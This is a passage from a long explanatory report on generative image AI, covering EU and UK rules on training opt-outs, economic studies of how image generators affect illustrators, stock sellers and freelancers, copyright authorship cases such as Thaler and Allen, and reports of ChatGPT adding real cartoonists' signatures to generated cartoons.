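The European Union has written rules on this kind of copying, while the United States relies on fair use. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, if they have lawful access to the works and the rights holder has not opted out. For work published online, the opt-out should be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine works for scientific purposes even if the rights holder objects.

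Because of these exceptions, Robert Kneschke, the photographer who had asked LAION to remove his pictures, lost his lawsuit in Hamburg in 2024 and again on appeal in December 2025. The stock site that carried his photograph had a notice in ordinary English forbidding automated copying, but the appeal court did not accept this as a machine-readable opt-out by the standards of 2021, when LAION copied the picture. Many artists' older notices would probably fail for the same reason.

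Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required makers of general-purpose models, including large image generators, to adopt a policy for respecting opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content. The Act's preamble extends the copyright duty to models trained outside Europe, which would close the gap that defeated Getty in London. But the summary describes sources in broad terms, such as the largest websites the company scraped, so an illustrator might learn that a company used a portfolio site without finding out whether it used her pictures.

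Britain allows copying for computer analysis only in non-commercial research, so a company that trained a commercial generator there on unlicensed pictures would have no specific exception to rely on. In December 2024 the government proposed an opt-out rule like the EU's, which met the opposition that Woodbridge and O'Hare describe. While Parliament debated the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the House of Lords voted repeatedly to make AI companies disclose what they had trained on, but the Commons rejected the idea. The Act instead required the government to report on the subject. In that report, published in March 2026, the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

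### What a court can settle

The London judgment did not clear Stability AI of all wrongdoing, though it is sometimes read that way. Paul Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that Smith noted evidence that the company had used Getty's pictures for training, probably in the United States. Artists object to this conduct, but it played no part in the result because Getty couldn't show that it happened in Britain. Smith had the order state that Getty had withdrawn the training claim and that the court had not decided it, according to Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings*.

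The location of the computers affects whether a British court can hear a claim, but it makes no moral difference to a photographer whose pictures a company used without asking. Goetze's argument that developers ignored artists' expectations applies equally in either country. Smith's finding about the model is relevant to the moral dispute because it counts against the claim that Stable Diffusion is a store of stolen pictures, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the company should have asked before using the pictures.

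## Whether generative AI takes work from artists

The writers who sued Meta could not show that AI would reduce their sales, but economists have studied its effect on pictures, using data from websites where artists post their work, sell it or find clients. Most have found some crowding out, meaning a fall in human-made work or sales caused by competition from AI-made work. Their estimates range from a 2 per cent fall in freelancers' jobs to a 28 per cent fall in sales of human-made stock images. On one Chinese site, however, artists received far more orders than before.

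### Illustrators and comic artists on Pixiv

Illustrators might post fewer pictures after a generator comes out because of the generator, because they post less every winter, or because the whole site is losing users. Researchers use difference-in-differences to try to separate these causes by comparing the change in an exposed group with the change in a similar, less exposed group.

In an invented example, illustrators post 100 pictures a month before the launch and 81 afterwards, while comic artists, for whom the generator is much less useful, go from 100 to 90. Comic artists kept up 90 per cent of their old output, so illustrators would probably have posted about 90 pictures without the generator. The estimated effect is

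(81 ÷ 100) ÷ (90 ÷ 100) − 1 = −10 per cent

The method assumes that the two groups' output would have changed in the same proportion if the generator had never appeared. The groups don't have to post the same number of pictures.

Kim and colleagues compared illustrators with comic artists on Pixiv, where AI pictures took a much larger share of new illustrations than of new comics after NovelAI's launch in October 2022. They followed about 675,000 illustrators and 60,000 comic artists who had posted before the launch. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of them switched mainly to AI, so the results describe artists who kept drawing. Illustrators' uploads fell by 10.1 per cent relative to those of comic artists.

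The fall was larger among illustrators who used their posts to sell something (14.3 per cent) than among the rest (9.4 per cent). The economists identified the sellers by links to sites such as Patreon. The difference is only weakly significant, although it becomes clearer when the count leaves out AI-made pictures (16.7 against 10.5 per cent).

Illustrators' and comic artists' uploads had moved together for eight months before the launch, which supports comparing the two groups. But about a fifth of the comic artists also posted a lot of illustrations, so the generator probably affected them too, which would make the estimate too small. Some viewers may also have turned to comics because AI pictures were filling the illustration pages, which would make the estimate too large.

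Anger, or a wish to keep work away from scrapers, is unlikely to explain the whole fall in artists' uploads, because viewers also bookmarked illustrations less. Bookmarks per illustration fell by roughly 30 per cent relative to comics, and they fell furthest for fan art of the games and series that attracted the most AI pictures. Where the monthly flow of AI pictures was larger by a tenth of a franchise's earlier monthly output, the fall in bookmarks was about 11 per cent greater. Uploads followed the same pattern, but more weakly.

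The competition came mostly from newcomers. Illustrators who joined after the launch posted about 90 per cent of the AI pictures, and those who relied on AI averaged 15 uploads a month, compared with 1.6 for established illustrators.

### What fewer uploads show about income

An illustrator who posts 10 per cent fewer pictures on Pixiv has not necessarily lost 10 per cent of her income, because pictures there are free to view. Artists earn money from monthly subscriptions to extra work, commissions, and printed books. She may be uploading less because she is busy with commissions, or because she now keeps her best work for subscribers.

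The fall in bookmarks is more worrying. Artists have to attract viewers before they can sell subscriptions, so less attention today probably means fewer subscribers later. But Kim and colleagues had no data on subscriptions or earnings, so the loss of income could be larger or smaller than the fall in uploads.

The data also end in March 2023, because Pixiv changed its rules on AI pictures that May. Nobody could repeat the comparison on today's pictures with much confidence. Current generators can draw consistent characters, so comic artists are no longer sheltered.

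### Sales of stock images

Stock photography gives better evidence about money. In December 2022 one of the largest stock sites announced that it would accept AI-generated images if sellers labelled them, but for legal reasons it did not allow these images to show real brands. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) uses this rule to compare about 1,450 search terms open to AI, such as "tennis ball", with about 400 closed to it, such as the names of well-known shops and fashion labels. The site charges the same price for every picture, so sellers could not respond by undercutting one another.

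A newer version of the research, which Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, presented in May 2026, gives rather different figures.

| Change in markets open to AI | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Active sellers of human-made images | −23% | −29% |
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| New human-made images | −20% | −15% |
| Total sales | +39% | +82% |
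| Sales of human-made images | −32% | −28% |

Every change goes in the same direction in both versions, but several of the sizes differ, so it would be unwise to quote any of them as exact. One difference arises partly because the calculation produces logarithms, which have to be converted into percentages, and the 2025 version gave the figure for total sales without converting it. Converted, 39 per cent becomes 48. The figure for human-made sales in the table is already converted. Stanford Graduate School of Business, where Goldberg teaches, described the fall in the number of human-made images as dramatic, which seems strong for a fall of 15 or 20 per cent.

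A rough estimate from the 2026 figures is that about a quarter of the AI images sold replaced a human-made one. For every 100 pictures the site would have sold without AI, it sold 182 with it, of which 72 were human-made and 110 AI-made. Human sellers therefore lost 28 sales, and the other 82 AI sales were additional. Some of those 82 may have replaced purchases from other sites or work that buyers would otherwise have hired illustrators to do, but this can't be determined from the site's records.

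A similar calculation suggests that the remaining human sellers each sold about as much as before on average, since their number fell by 29 per cent and their combined sales by 28 per cent. Their combined uploads fell by only 15 per cent, so each uploaded about a fifth more images for the same sales. On these figures, the losses would have fallen mainly on people who left. This estimate is crude because it combines separate averages.

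A seller who "left" may also still be selling. Sellers count as active under a search term only in months when they publish something there, so a photographer who switched from tennis balls to mountains looks the same as one who gave up photography. Not all the departures followed a loss of sales, either. In the 2025 version, the number of people selling human-made images fell by about 16 per cent in the first six months after the announcement, before the new policy took effect. Some artists evidently left because they expected to lose sales, or because they objected.

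The sales figures are also indirect, because Goldberg and Lam could see whether a picture had ever sold but not how many times. This gap matters less than it might, because buyers want images that nobody else has used and 73 per cent of the pictures had never sold.

### What buyers gained

Buyers on the stock site benefited from the change because they had more and better pictures to choose from at the same prices. Goldberg estimates that average quality rose by 10 per cent overall and by 2 per cent for human-made images. Quality here means how likely a picture is to sell, as predicted by a program trained on earlier sales, so a dull picture can score highly.

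Goldberg also found that the AI images were heavily concentrated among similar kinds of picture, which limits their value because another near-identical image doesn't help a buyer much. Supply has still grown enormously. *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (PetaPixel, 2025) reports that the site had about 313 million AI images, compared with 342 million conventional ones. Sellers had uploaded the AI images in about three years, while the rest took 20. These figures count images on offer rather than sales, and an image that nobody buys doesn't directly take a sale from anyone.

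### Jobs on freelance sites

Studies of freelance work seem to contradict one another. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, looked at about 80,000 freelancers on Upwork, a large site where clients hire people for short projects. After DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out in 2022, people offering design, image and art services got 2.1 per cent fewer jobs a month than other freelancers and earned 5.2 per cent less. The average freelancer in the data earned only about $200 a month on the site, so the loss was about $10 a month.

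Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, found a much bigger effect. The number of image-creation jobs that clients advertised fell by 17 per cent after image generators arrived. But Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found no significant effect on image work at another leading site, and suggested that the generators of the time were not powerful enough to cause one.

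Liu and colleagues found no significant effect, but their results don't rule one out. They estimated that image jobs fell by about 5 per cent after ChatGPT's launch brought attention to AI in general, with a margin of error from a fall of 11 per cent to a rise of 1 per cent. For the money that clients paid, the margin runs from a fall of 23 per cent to a rise of 12 per cent. The small losses that Hui and colleagues found are well within those ranges, so the two studies don't really conflict.

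The 17 per cent fall in advertised jobs lies outside the range for jobs, and part of the disagreement is probably real. The researchers used different sites and defined image work differently. Liu and colleagues grouped jobs by the skills that clients asked for, so a group could mix jobs that a generator can do, such as a quick illustration, with jobs that it could not do in 2023.

The 17 per cent and 2.1 per cent figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first counts jobs in the whole market and the second counts jobs per person. If 17 per cent of jobs disappear and 15 per cent of freelancers give up, those who remain lose only about 2 per cent each. Hui and colleagues could see only profiles that were still active in April 2023, so their data left out people who had closed their accounts, who had probably done worst. They also could not see work that freelancers found elsewhere.

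All three studies stop in 2023 or concern the first generation of tools. More recent evidence comes from interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026). Of the 11 who worked in design and media, 10 used generative AI, 7 said it was replacing tasks, jobs or demand for people like them, and 6 did both. Mostafizur Rahman, a 25-year-old student who does graphic design and video editing, said that a logo used to take three to five days and AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. Eleven people are too few to show how common this is, but their answers show that freelancers can use AI and still lose work to it.

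*AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) distinguishes how much AI changes a job from how much it endangers the worker's living. A designer who now makes logos in 15 minutes with AI has seen her job change completely, but she is poorer only if clients pay her less in total, either because each logo is cheaper or because they now make their own.

### A Chinese site where orders rose

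The most optimistic evidence comes from Mihuashi, a leading Chinese site where people commission pictures from freelance artists. On 6 October 2022 hackers leaked NovelAI's image model, which made it free to use, and instructions for running it spread quickly on Chinese social media. In *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023) compared orders for "tachie", full-length drawings of anime characters, with orders for wallpapers, which they thought the model could not do well. They report that the average price of a tachie fell by 64 per cent, while the number of orders rose by 121 per cent and total revenue rose by 56 per cent.

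Those three figures can't all be right, because revenue is price multiplied by the number of orders. A price cut of 64 per cent with 121 per cent more orders would leave

0.36 × 2.21 = 0.80

or 20 per cent less revenue. As with the stock-image sales, the problem is that the paper presents logarithms as percentages. After conversion, the price fell by about 47 per cent, orders rose by 235 per cent and revenue rose by 76 per cent. The corrected result is better for artists than the published one.

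There are stronger reasons for caution. The study compares only two markets, so anything else that made character drawings popular that autumn, such as a fashion among people who stream as animated characters, would look like an effect of AI. The paper's margins of error are practically zero only because the method can't measure uncertainty with two markets. Revenue means the lowest price each client offered, including for orders that nobody completed, although the results for completed orders are similar.

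Most of the growth came from people who wanted a cheap picture for personal use. Commercial orders changed much less, and their price fell by only about 9 per cent. The average price fell steeply largely because new customers with small budgets joined the market, not because existing clients paid half as much.

Artists who had registered before the leak won 97 per cent of the completed orders, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that artists "should embrace generative AI rather than resist it". This goes beyond their evidence, because they did not observe whether those artists used AI or how long each picture took. At the new average price, an artist needs nearly twice as many orders to earn the same amount, which means longer hours unless each picture takes about half the time. The gain from higher output can also go to the employer, as it did for a game artist in the Chinese painters' study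 whose workload multiplied while the salary hardly moved.

### What trade bodies report

Surveys by artists' organisations give much higher figures than the studies of websites. In early 2024 the Society of Authors found that 26 per cent of illustrators had lost work because of AI and 37 per cent had a lower income, according to CEPIC's *The Silent Collapse*. In November 2026 the Association of Illustrators reported that almost half of UK illustrators had lost work to AI, and the Association of Photographers has put the figure for photographers at 58 per cent.

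Surveys count the illustrators who have lost work, while the freelance studies measure changes in the total amount of work. An illustrator who lost one small job in three years counts the same in a survey as one who lost her whole business. If half of illustrators have each lost a tenth of their commissions, the total amount of work has fallen by only 5 per cent, which is well within the range found in the freelance studies.

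People also choose whether to answer these surveys, which can distort the results. If a quarter of 10,000 illustrators had lost work to AI, and 15 per cent of those responded but only 5 per cent of the others did, each group would return 375 forms. Even if everyone answered truthfully, the survey would suggest that half of illustrators had lost work, twice the true share.

Respondents can also be wrong about whether AI took work from them. A client who generates a picture rarely tells the illustrator who would otherwise have drawn it, so some losses go unnoticed. Other illustrators may blame AI for work they lost because a magazine was shrinking or the year was bad. It is hard to say which mistake is more common.

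The trade bodies campaign for licensing and payment, and high figures help their case, so it is worth asking how they recruited respondents. The same question applies to companies that sell AI tools and publish favourable surveys of their customers. The trade bodies' results are still worth considering because their members include many established professionals with private clients, whose losses would never appear in data from Upwork or Pixiv.

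CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, calculates that the stock-image business would lose between $232 million and $698 million a year if AI displaced 5 to 15 per cent of demand. This is weaker evidence than any of the surveys because the percentages are assumptions, not measurements of lost demand.

### Salaried artists

Very little of this evidence concerns employees. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) warn that freelance sites cover only a small part of the labour market and mostly leave out work done in teams. Clients on these sites can stop hiring from one week to the next, so the effects of a new tool are likely to appear there earlier than in a games studio with permanent staff.

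The wider studies they review have mixed results. American companies that adopted AI reduced their hiring of people aged 22 to 25 by 13 per cent, while in Denmark the effects on employment and pay were under 1 per cent. In China, employers advertised less often for skills that AI can easily replace, including design, and more often for creativity and problem-solving. None of these results is specific to illustrators or concept artists. National employment statistics would also miss much of the harm, since an illustrator who loses half her commissions still counts as self-employed.

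### Who loses and who gains

There is little good evidence that generative AI harms beginners while leaving the best artists safe. On Pixiv, the most prolific 1 per cent of illustrators cut their uploads by about 15 per cent, while the less active half increased theirs by 7 per cent. Kim and colleagues speculate that less experienced artists may have used AI for sketches or finishing touches. On Upwork, a good record and high past earnings did not protect freelancers, and there were signs that the top ones lost more.

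Goldberg, on the other hand, infers from a rise in the average quality of human-made images that mainly weaker sellers left the stock site. These results measure different things, since the most prolific illustrators are not necessarily the most skilled, and a stock photographer whose pictures seldom sell may be excellent at photographing something few businesses want.

The subject of a picture seems to matter as much as the skill. In Goldberg and Lam's 2025 results, the number of people selling human-made images fell by about 24 per cent in markets for subjects such as landscapes and objects, but by about 20 per cent in markets for pictures of people. The site requires a signed release from anyone recognisable in a picture. A photographer can get one from a model, but the requirement is awkward to meet when a generated face happens to resemble somebody. This legal rule, intended to protect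 the people pictured, may therefore also have given photographers a little protection.

Artists have responded by shifting to other subjects. The Pixiv illustrators whose fan art faced the most AI competition began drawing characters from more franchises, and those who had relied on the descriptive tags that AI users favoured used them less. Human sellers on the stock site moved into specialised subjects. This may not protect them for long, because Goldberg and Lam's 2025 version found that AI images grew proportionally fastest in small markets, where a few newcomers can outnumber the existing sellers.

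Newcomers using image generators reached buyers they could not have reached before, but the stock site had so many new images that each one was less likely to sell. The site gained from the extra sales regardless of who made the images. Pixiv may have gained from the extra traffic. Its interests differ from those of its artists because it can profit from AI users who draw viewers away from them.

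The people who gain most from generative AI may be those who never hired an artist. People now generate far more pictures than they ever commissioned, so most generated images can't have replaced an illustrator's work, and their number is a poor measure of how much work has been lost. An illustrator loses a commission when a café owner generates a poster he would once have paid for, but not when he would once have put up a handwritten notice.

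The stock-image study is the best evidence so far for a court considering whether AI-made pictures damage the market for human-made ones. It doesn't show how much of the damage came from training on artists' work without permission, because a generator trained only on licensed work could have filled the same site with images.

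## Who counts as the author of an AI-made image

When a seller generates a picture and offers it on a stock site as their own work, people disagree about who its author is. Some name the seller, while others name the company that built the generator, the artists whose pictures it learned from, or the software that placed every line and shadow. Some philosophers think such a picture has no author at all. The answer affects who can stop others from copying the picture and who deserves praise or blame for it.

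### Four tests of authorship

People who disagree about authorship are often applying different tests. The tests define the author as whoever decides what the picture looks like (control), whoever meant to make it (intention), whoever did the work (labour), or whoever can explain the picture and answer for it (responsibility). There was little need to choose between them when an illustrator drew by hand, because that person normally passes all four, but with an image generator different parties pass different tests.

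| Candidate | Control over this picture | Intention to make it | Labour | Can answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person who writes the prompt | Over subject and mood, less over details | Yes | From seconds to weeks | Yes |
| Developer | Over what the generator can do | No | A great deal, on the generator | For the generator's general behaviour |
| Artists in the training data | None | No | A great deal, on other pictures | No |
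| The machine | Produces the details | None that most philosophers accept | None in the moral sense | No |

The person who writes the prompt has the best claim to authorship overall. The main objection is that a client who commissions a poster also has an idea, describes it and sends drafts back with notes, yet the illustrator is the poster's author. A user can reply that no illustrator has a rival claim to an AI-made image, but a client doesn't become the author just because there is no other.

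Developers have a weak claim to authorship of most pictures made with their generators, which they never see, just as a piano maker isn't the composer of what people play. Their claim is much stronger when they are artists themselves. Vlaad (2026), in *Art, Authorship, and Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis in philosophy, discusses Anna Ridler's *Mosaic Virus*, in which generated tulips show signs of disease as the price of bitcoin rises. Ridler photographed and labelled thousands of tulips and trained a model on the pictures. She was developer, source artist and user at once, and few would deny that she is the author. Authorship is hard to assign mainly when these roles are split among strangers.

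The artists in the training data did a great deal of work, but each typically had too small an effect on the generator to count as an author of its images. The exception is a near-copy, whose author is the artist who made the original. Artists may still deserve payment for the use of their work when they aren't authors of the image.

Alice Helliwell, in the essays by Avdeeff and colleagues, argues that credit for an image should depend on how much the person controlled it. She also thinks that more autonomous systems may one day earn some credit. Vlaad reports that philosophers are reluctant to call either the software or its user the author, and that some propose shared authorship. For AI-generated texts, Vlaad replaces the author with a curator, who discovers a text instead of creating it. This idea also fits someone who generates a hundred images and keeps one.

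### Stephen Thaler's machine

American courts have refused to recognize a machine as an author. In November 2018 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register copyright in *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, a picture he described as "created autonomously by machine". He named his program, the Creativity Machine, as the sole author, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ files SCOTUS brief opposing Thaler's bid*. The US Copyright Office refused because the picture had no human author. A federal judge upheld the refusal in August 2023, finding that human authorship is essential to a copyright claim.

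The appeals court in Washington agreed in 2025, mainly because the Copyright Act makes little sense if a machine can be an author. The Act gives authors ownership of their copyrights, but a machine can't own property. Most copyrights last for the author's lifetime plus 70 years, and a machine has no lifetime in the human sense.

The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 (Mills, 2026, *Supreme Court Lets Stand Ruling That Bars AI Copyright*). The justices turn away most appeals without deciding whether the lower court was right, so the refusal did not affirm the ruling, though people sometimes describe it that way.

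Thaler had also asked the appeals court to treat him as the author because he built and used the machine. The judges would not consider this because he had waived the argument at the Copyright Office. The case didn't settle whether a person who uses a generator can be the author of the result. The law firm Munck Wilson calls this open question the "Thaler gap".

### When a prompt gives enough control

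The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone don't give users of current generators enough control to make them authors. It reasoned that prompts are instructions that convey ideas, which copyright doesn't protect.

The Office illustrated this with a picture of a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. The prompt described the lighting and fog in detail but not the cat's breed, pose or expression, so the software supplied them. The software also added a human hand, not mentioned in the prompt, to hold the newspaper. The Office compared revising and resubmitting a prompt to re-rolling dice. Hours of effort don't make the user an author either, because American copyright doesn't protect hard work on its own.

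Supporters of AI artists pointed out that Jackson Pollock couldn't predict exactly where his paint would land. The US Copyright Office replied that Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and the place of each addition, and carried out those choices with his own body. That is a good answer about Pollock, but it makes control a matter of degree, and image generators have since become better at following instructions. OpenAI's current generator can keep a character consistent through repeated edits, so a patient user could now specify a cat's breed, pose and expression one at a time. The Office accepted that future tools might give users enough control. It is unclear whether today's tools do, because the user still describes each change and the software draws it.

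Users can already hold copyright in parts of a work made with AI. In *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic with Midjourney images, the US Copyright Office protected the text and the arrangement but not the images themselves. An illustrator who gives a generator her own sketch keeps her rights in whatever remains visible of it. In January 2025 the Office also registered *A Single Piece of American Cheese*, which Kent Keirsey, who runs the AI company Invoke, made with about 35 rounds of inpainting. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the generated parts. These rules favour assistive use, because people can claim more of a work when they draw, edit or arrange more of it themselves.

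### Jason Allen's prize picture

Jason Allen, whose Midjourney picture won at the Colorado State Fair in 2022, says that he is the author and Midjourney was his tool, whereas Thaler said that his machine had worked alone.

Allen applied to register the picture in September 2022, and the Office had refused three times by September 2023, as McBrayer's *Generative AI, Human Inputs, and Copyright Protection* recounts. He said he had used more than 600 prompts. The Office asked him to exclude the material Midjourney had generated from his claim, which might have let him register his own later edits, but he refused. He sued in September 2024. Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that his first lawyer asked to withdraw because Allen had not paid all his bills, and that Allen then hired Thaler's lawyer.

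Allen compares Midjourney to a camera. According to Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough*, he relies on an 1884 Supreme Court case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. The Court upheld the copyright in the photograph because Napoleon Sarony had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and arranged the light. But Sarony could see the scene before he took the picture, while Allen saw each composition only after Midjourney had produced it.

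Midjourney normally returns four images for each prompt, so 600 prompts could produce about 2,400 candidates. Allen must have used judgement in choosing among them and deciding what to ask for next. A photographer may also choose one frame out of thousands, but has pointed the camera for each one. The judge has to decide whether prompting and choosing amount to making the picture.

In his motion of August 2025, Allen also argues that the picture can't be ordinary because it "literally won a state art competition", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025). The prize is evidence that the picture was good, but it doesn't show who composed it. In January 2026 the Office asked the judge to uphold its refusal, arguing that Allen was claiming expression that Midjourney had created. McBrayer expected a decision by the third quarter of 2026.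 The case was still undecided on 7 July, when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another Copyright Test* (2026), and no ruling seems to have followed.

Illustrators who refuse to use AI have a practical reason to hope that Allen loses, because a company that can't stop competitors from copying its AI-generated mascot has a good reason to pay a person to draw one. But the same rule can leave small creators without protection, as in a dispute over "Italian brainrot", a set of absurd AI-generated characters popular with children.

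Tung Tung Tung Sahur, a wooden figure with a bat, is one of these characters. Spyder Games, one of the companies behind the hit game *Steal a Brainrot*, has sued Mementum Labs, a French company that represents several of the characters' young creators. Spyder argues that Mementum can't show that a human authored the characters, according to GamesBeat's *The battle over Tung Tung Tung Sahur*. A lawyer for the creators' side told the US public radio network NPR that a rich company shouldn't be able to make millions from characters without paying their creators "merely because AI played some role" (WVPE, 2026). The case was still open in October 2026. If the creators lose, the company that earns the most from the characters will owe their creators nothing under copyright.

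### How China and Britain treat prompted pictures

In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that copyright protected a picture of a young woman that a man named Li had made with Stable Diffusion and posted online. A blogger named Liu had used the picture to illustrate a poem, without Li's permission or watermark. The court ordered Liu to apologise and pay Li 500 yuan, about $70.

The judges reasoned that the picture reflected Li's own judgement, because he had chosen and ordered the prompts, set the model's parameters and adjusted them until he was satisfied. They held that the software couldn't be an author under Chinese law and that its developers had only supplied a tool. The US Copyright Office would probably have refused to register Li's picture, because he had left many of its details to the software. Both approaches require a human author, but they differ on how much of the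 picture that person has to decide.

Since the Beijing decision, Chinese courts have protected some prompted images and not others. In a case announced in 2025, a court in Changshu protected an image, made with Midjourney and then Photoshop, of a heart on Shanghai's waterfront. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect images of a butterfly-shaped chair because the designer had no adequate record of making them and couldn't recreate them. The Beijing Internet Court itself later turned down a claimant who offered only a later reconstruction of the process.

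Someone who runs Stable Diffusion at home can save the prompt, settings and starting noise and make the same picture again, but many online services make this harder. Repeating a picture shows that the claimant's settings produced it, though not that the claimant foresaw it. Still, the later rulings bring China somewhat closer to the American position, because a claimant now needs evidence of creative choices as well as a finished picture.

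Britain's 1988 copyright act, by contrast, covers works that a computer generates without a human author. It treats whoever made the "arrangements necessary" for creating the work as the author. That could be the user or the developer, and judges have rarely had to decide which. In its December 2024 consultation, the government suggested abolishing the rule unless someone could show that it was useful.

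### Whether the pictures are art

Cave paintings are art but have no copyright owner, so the legal rulings don't settle whether AI images are art. Vlaad considers three kinds of theory about what makes something art. One defines art by the features an audience can perceive, and another by how the object came about. The third, the buck-passing account, holds that something is art if it belongs to one of the arts, such as painting or photography, and leaves it to theories of each art to explain what belongs to it.

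Vlaad applies all three to *The Electrician*, a picture Boris Eldagsen made with DALL-E 2 in the style of an old photograph. It won a category at the 2023 Sony World Photography Awards, but Eldagsen turned down the prize. Vlaad concludes that some AI-generated images can count as art under contemporary theories.

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang, the best-known opponent of this view, argued in 2024 that art results from making many choices. Someone who writes a 10,000-word story makes roughly 10,000 choices, while someone who writes a hundred-word prompt makes about a hundred and leaves the rest to software. But Chiang also discussed the film director Bennett Miller, who generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2 to arrive at an exhibition of 20. By Chiang's argument, then, a generator can produce art if the user makes enough choices.

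The number of choices a person makes is also a poor test of whether the result is art. Marcel Duchamp's *Fountain* is a factory-made urinal that he turned on its back, signed with an invented name and submitted to an exhibition. He made few choices about its shape, yet most histories of modern art include it. His important choice was to present it as art, and someone can do the same with an image generated from a one-line prompt.

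Vlaad argues that mass-produced AI images are mostly bad art, rather than not art at all. This seems better than denying that they are art, because a critic can then ask why a picture fails. Vlaad considers two accounts of such failure, in which a work either doesn't carry out its maker's intentions or doesn't form an organic whole. The first account fits some AI images awkwardly, because a user who wanted any cheerful poster and got one has carried out their intention, however dull the poster is.

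Other users have much more specific intentions. Vlaad describes "bias-prompting", in which artists deliberately exploit a generator's biases to make pictures with a quality Vlaad calls misalignment. These artists make the biases the subject of the picture, whereas a designer who accepts the generator's usual look lets those biases determine the result.

In their essays, Melissa Avdeeff and colleagues disagree about whether an audience should care who made a work. Claire Benn predicts that AI will make human authors more important. She thinks many of Taylor Swift's fans would stop listening if they learned that someone else had written her lyrics, even though the songs would sound the same. Avdeeff points to a 2023 song with AI imitations of the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, which many listeners said was better than Drake's own music. Both may be right, since people can want personal confession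 from one song and only a good tune from another. Similarly, a reader may love a picture book partly because of who drew it but never wonder who drew the diagram on a medicine packet.

### "It is not art" and "it wrongs artists"

The claims that AI images aren't art and that they wrong artists don't imply each other, though critics often make them together. Ridler's tulips are art, and they were made without using anyone else's pictures. A generated photograph of a frying pan for a catalogue probably isn't art, but the photographers whose work trained the generator could still object. A superb painting can also wrong somebody, as when a painter passes it off as another artist's.

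Critics weaken their case against image generators when they mix the claim that AI pictures are worthless with the claim that AI companies stole from artists. If protest depends on the pictures being worthless, each impressive one seems to refute it. The artists who objected to Christie's auction accused AI companies of "mass theft", and that accusation doesn't depend on the quality of the works in the sale. Proving that a generated picture is bad also wouldn't show that its maker owed anyone anything.

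Someone who presents a prompted picture as their own drawing claims credit for work they did not do. In 2026, ChatGPT was found to be crediting pictures to artists who had never seen them.

### Cartoons signed with other people's names

After the singer Dolly Parton died in August 2026, a cartoon of her entering heaven arm in arm with the actor Tim Curry spread widely online. It carried the signature "BLOPER", which Brendan Loper uses on his cartoons for *The New Yorker*, but Loper had not drawn it. A Parton fan had asked ChatGPT for "a New Yorker-style cartoon" and posted the result on Facebook, according to TechSpot's *ChatGPT keeps signing fake New Yorker cartoons with real artists' names* (2026). Strangers wrote to Loper to ask whether the cartoon was his.

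In an investigation for the journalism site Nieman Lab, Andrew Deck found that OpenAI's image generator had used the signatures of more than 15 of the magazine's cartoonists. In his own tests it reproduced the signatures of Saul Steinberg and George Booth, who are both dead and can't disown the drawings. The Daily Cartoonist's *AI Now Scraping Signatures As Well As Cartoonists’ Styles* (2026) quotes Loper telling Deck that a signature is "the certificate of authenticity".

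OpenAI declined to explain how its models might have learned the signatures. Most likely, they learned that *New Yorker* cartoons usually have a signature near the edge. Stable Diffusion sometimes reproduced Getty's watermarks, which are similarly common on stock photographs. OpenAI signed a licensing deal with the magazine's owner, Condé Nast, in 2024, but a spokesperson for the magazine said it had never allowed any developer of language models to train on its cartoons.

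False attribution and missing credit are different wrongs. Artists who ask for "credit" usually want a company to acknowledge whose work trained its generator. The signature misleads viewers into thinking that Loper drew the Parton cartoon, so he may be blamed for a poor joke while OpenAI doesn't acknowledge his real ones. If ChatGPT stopped adding signatures, that would end this false attribution, but Loper could still object to the training. Another of the cartoonists, Jason Adam Katzenstein, is more worried about losing work. He told Nieman Lab that the aim is to make cartoonists obsolete "because we cost money and take time", as quoted in The A.V. Club's *AI has come for comics on stage and in The New Yorker*.

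Perhaps nobody intended to deceive anyone about the Parton cartoon. The fan asked for a style and may not have noticed the signature, and the software doesn't understand what a signature means. No one would then be to blame under an intention test, but OpenAI would be under a responsibility test, because it built the generator and can change it. After Nieman Lab contacted the company, ChatGPT began showing a warning when users asked for *New Yorker*-style cartoons, but it was still putting real cartoonists' names on some generic cartoons when the investigation came out.

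Artists have few direct legal remedies. British law gives people a right not to have a work falsely attributed to them. The closest American right covers only physical works that are single originals or signed and numbered editions of up to 200, so it is little use against a picture on Facebook. Trademark law may help more, since it gave Getty its one success in London. A commenter at The Daily Cartoonist suggested that cartoonists register their signatures as trademarks, as the *Donald Duck* artist Don Rosa had to do with his name to stop Disney using it without paying him.

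## Disclosure, labels and proof of human work

Disclosure means telling clients, buyers or viewers that a picture's maker used AI. Without it, strangers who saw the Dolly Parton cartoon had to write to Brendan Loper to find out whether he had drawn it.

People who otherwise disagree about generative AI often agree that its use should be disclosed. Artists who refuse AI want clients to be able to find them. During the 2022 protests, 80 Level's *ArtStation's Artists Have United in Protest Against AI-Generated Images* quoted Jon Neimeister, lead 2D artist on the game *Smite*, who warned that art directors hire through ArtStation and would leave if AI images flooded the site. He thought AI work didn't belong there without proper tags and filters. Artists who use AI openly also have a reason to want disclosure, because labeling their work answers the charge that they are passing off generated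 pictures as drawings.

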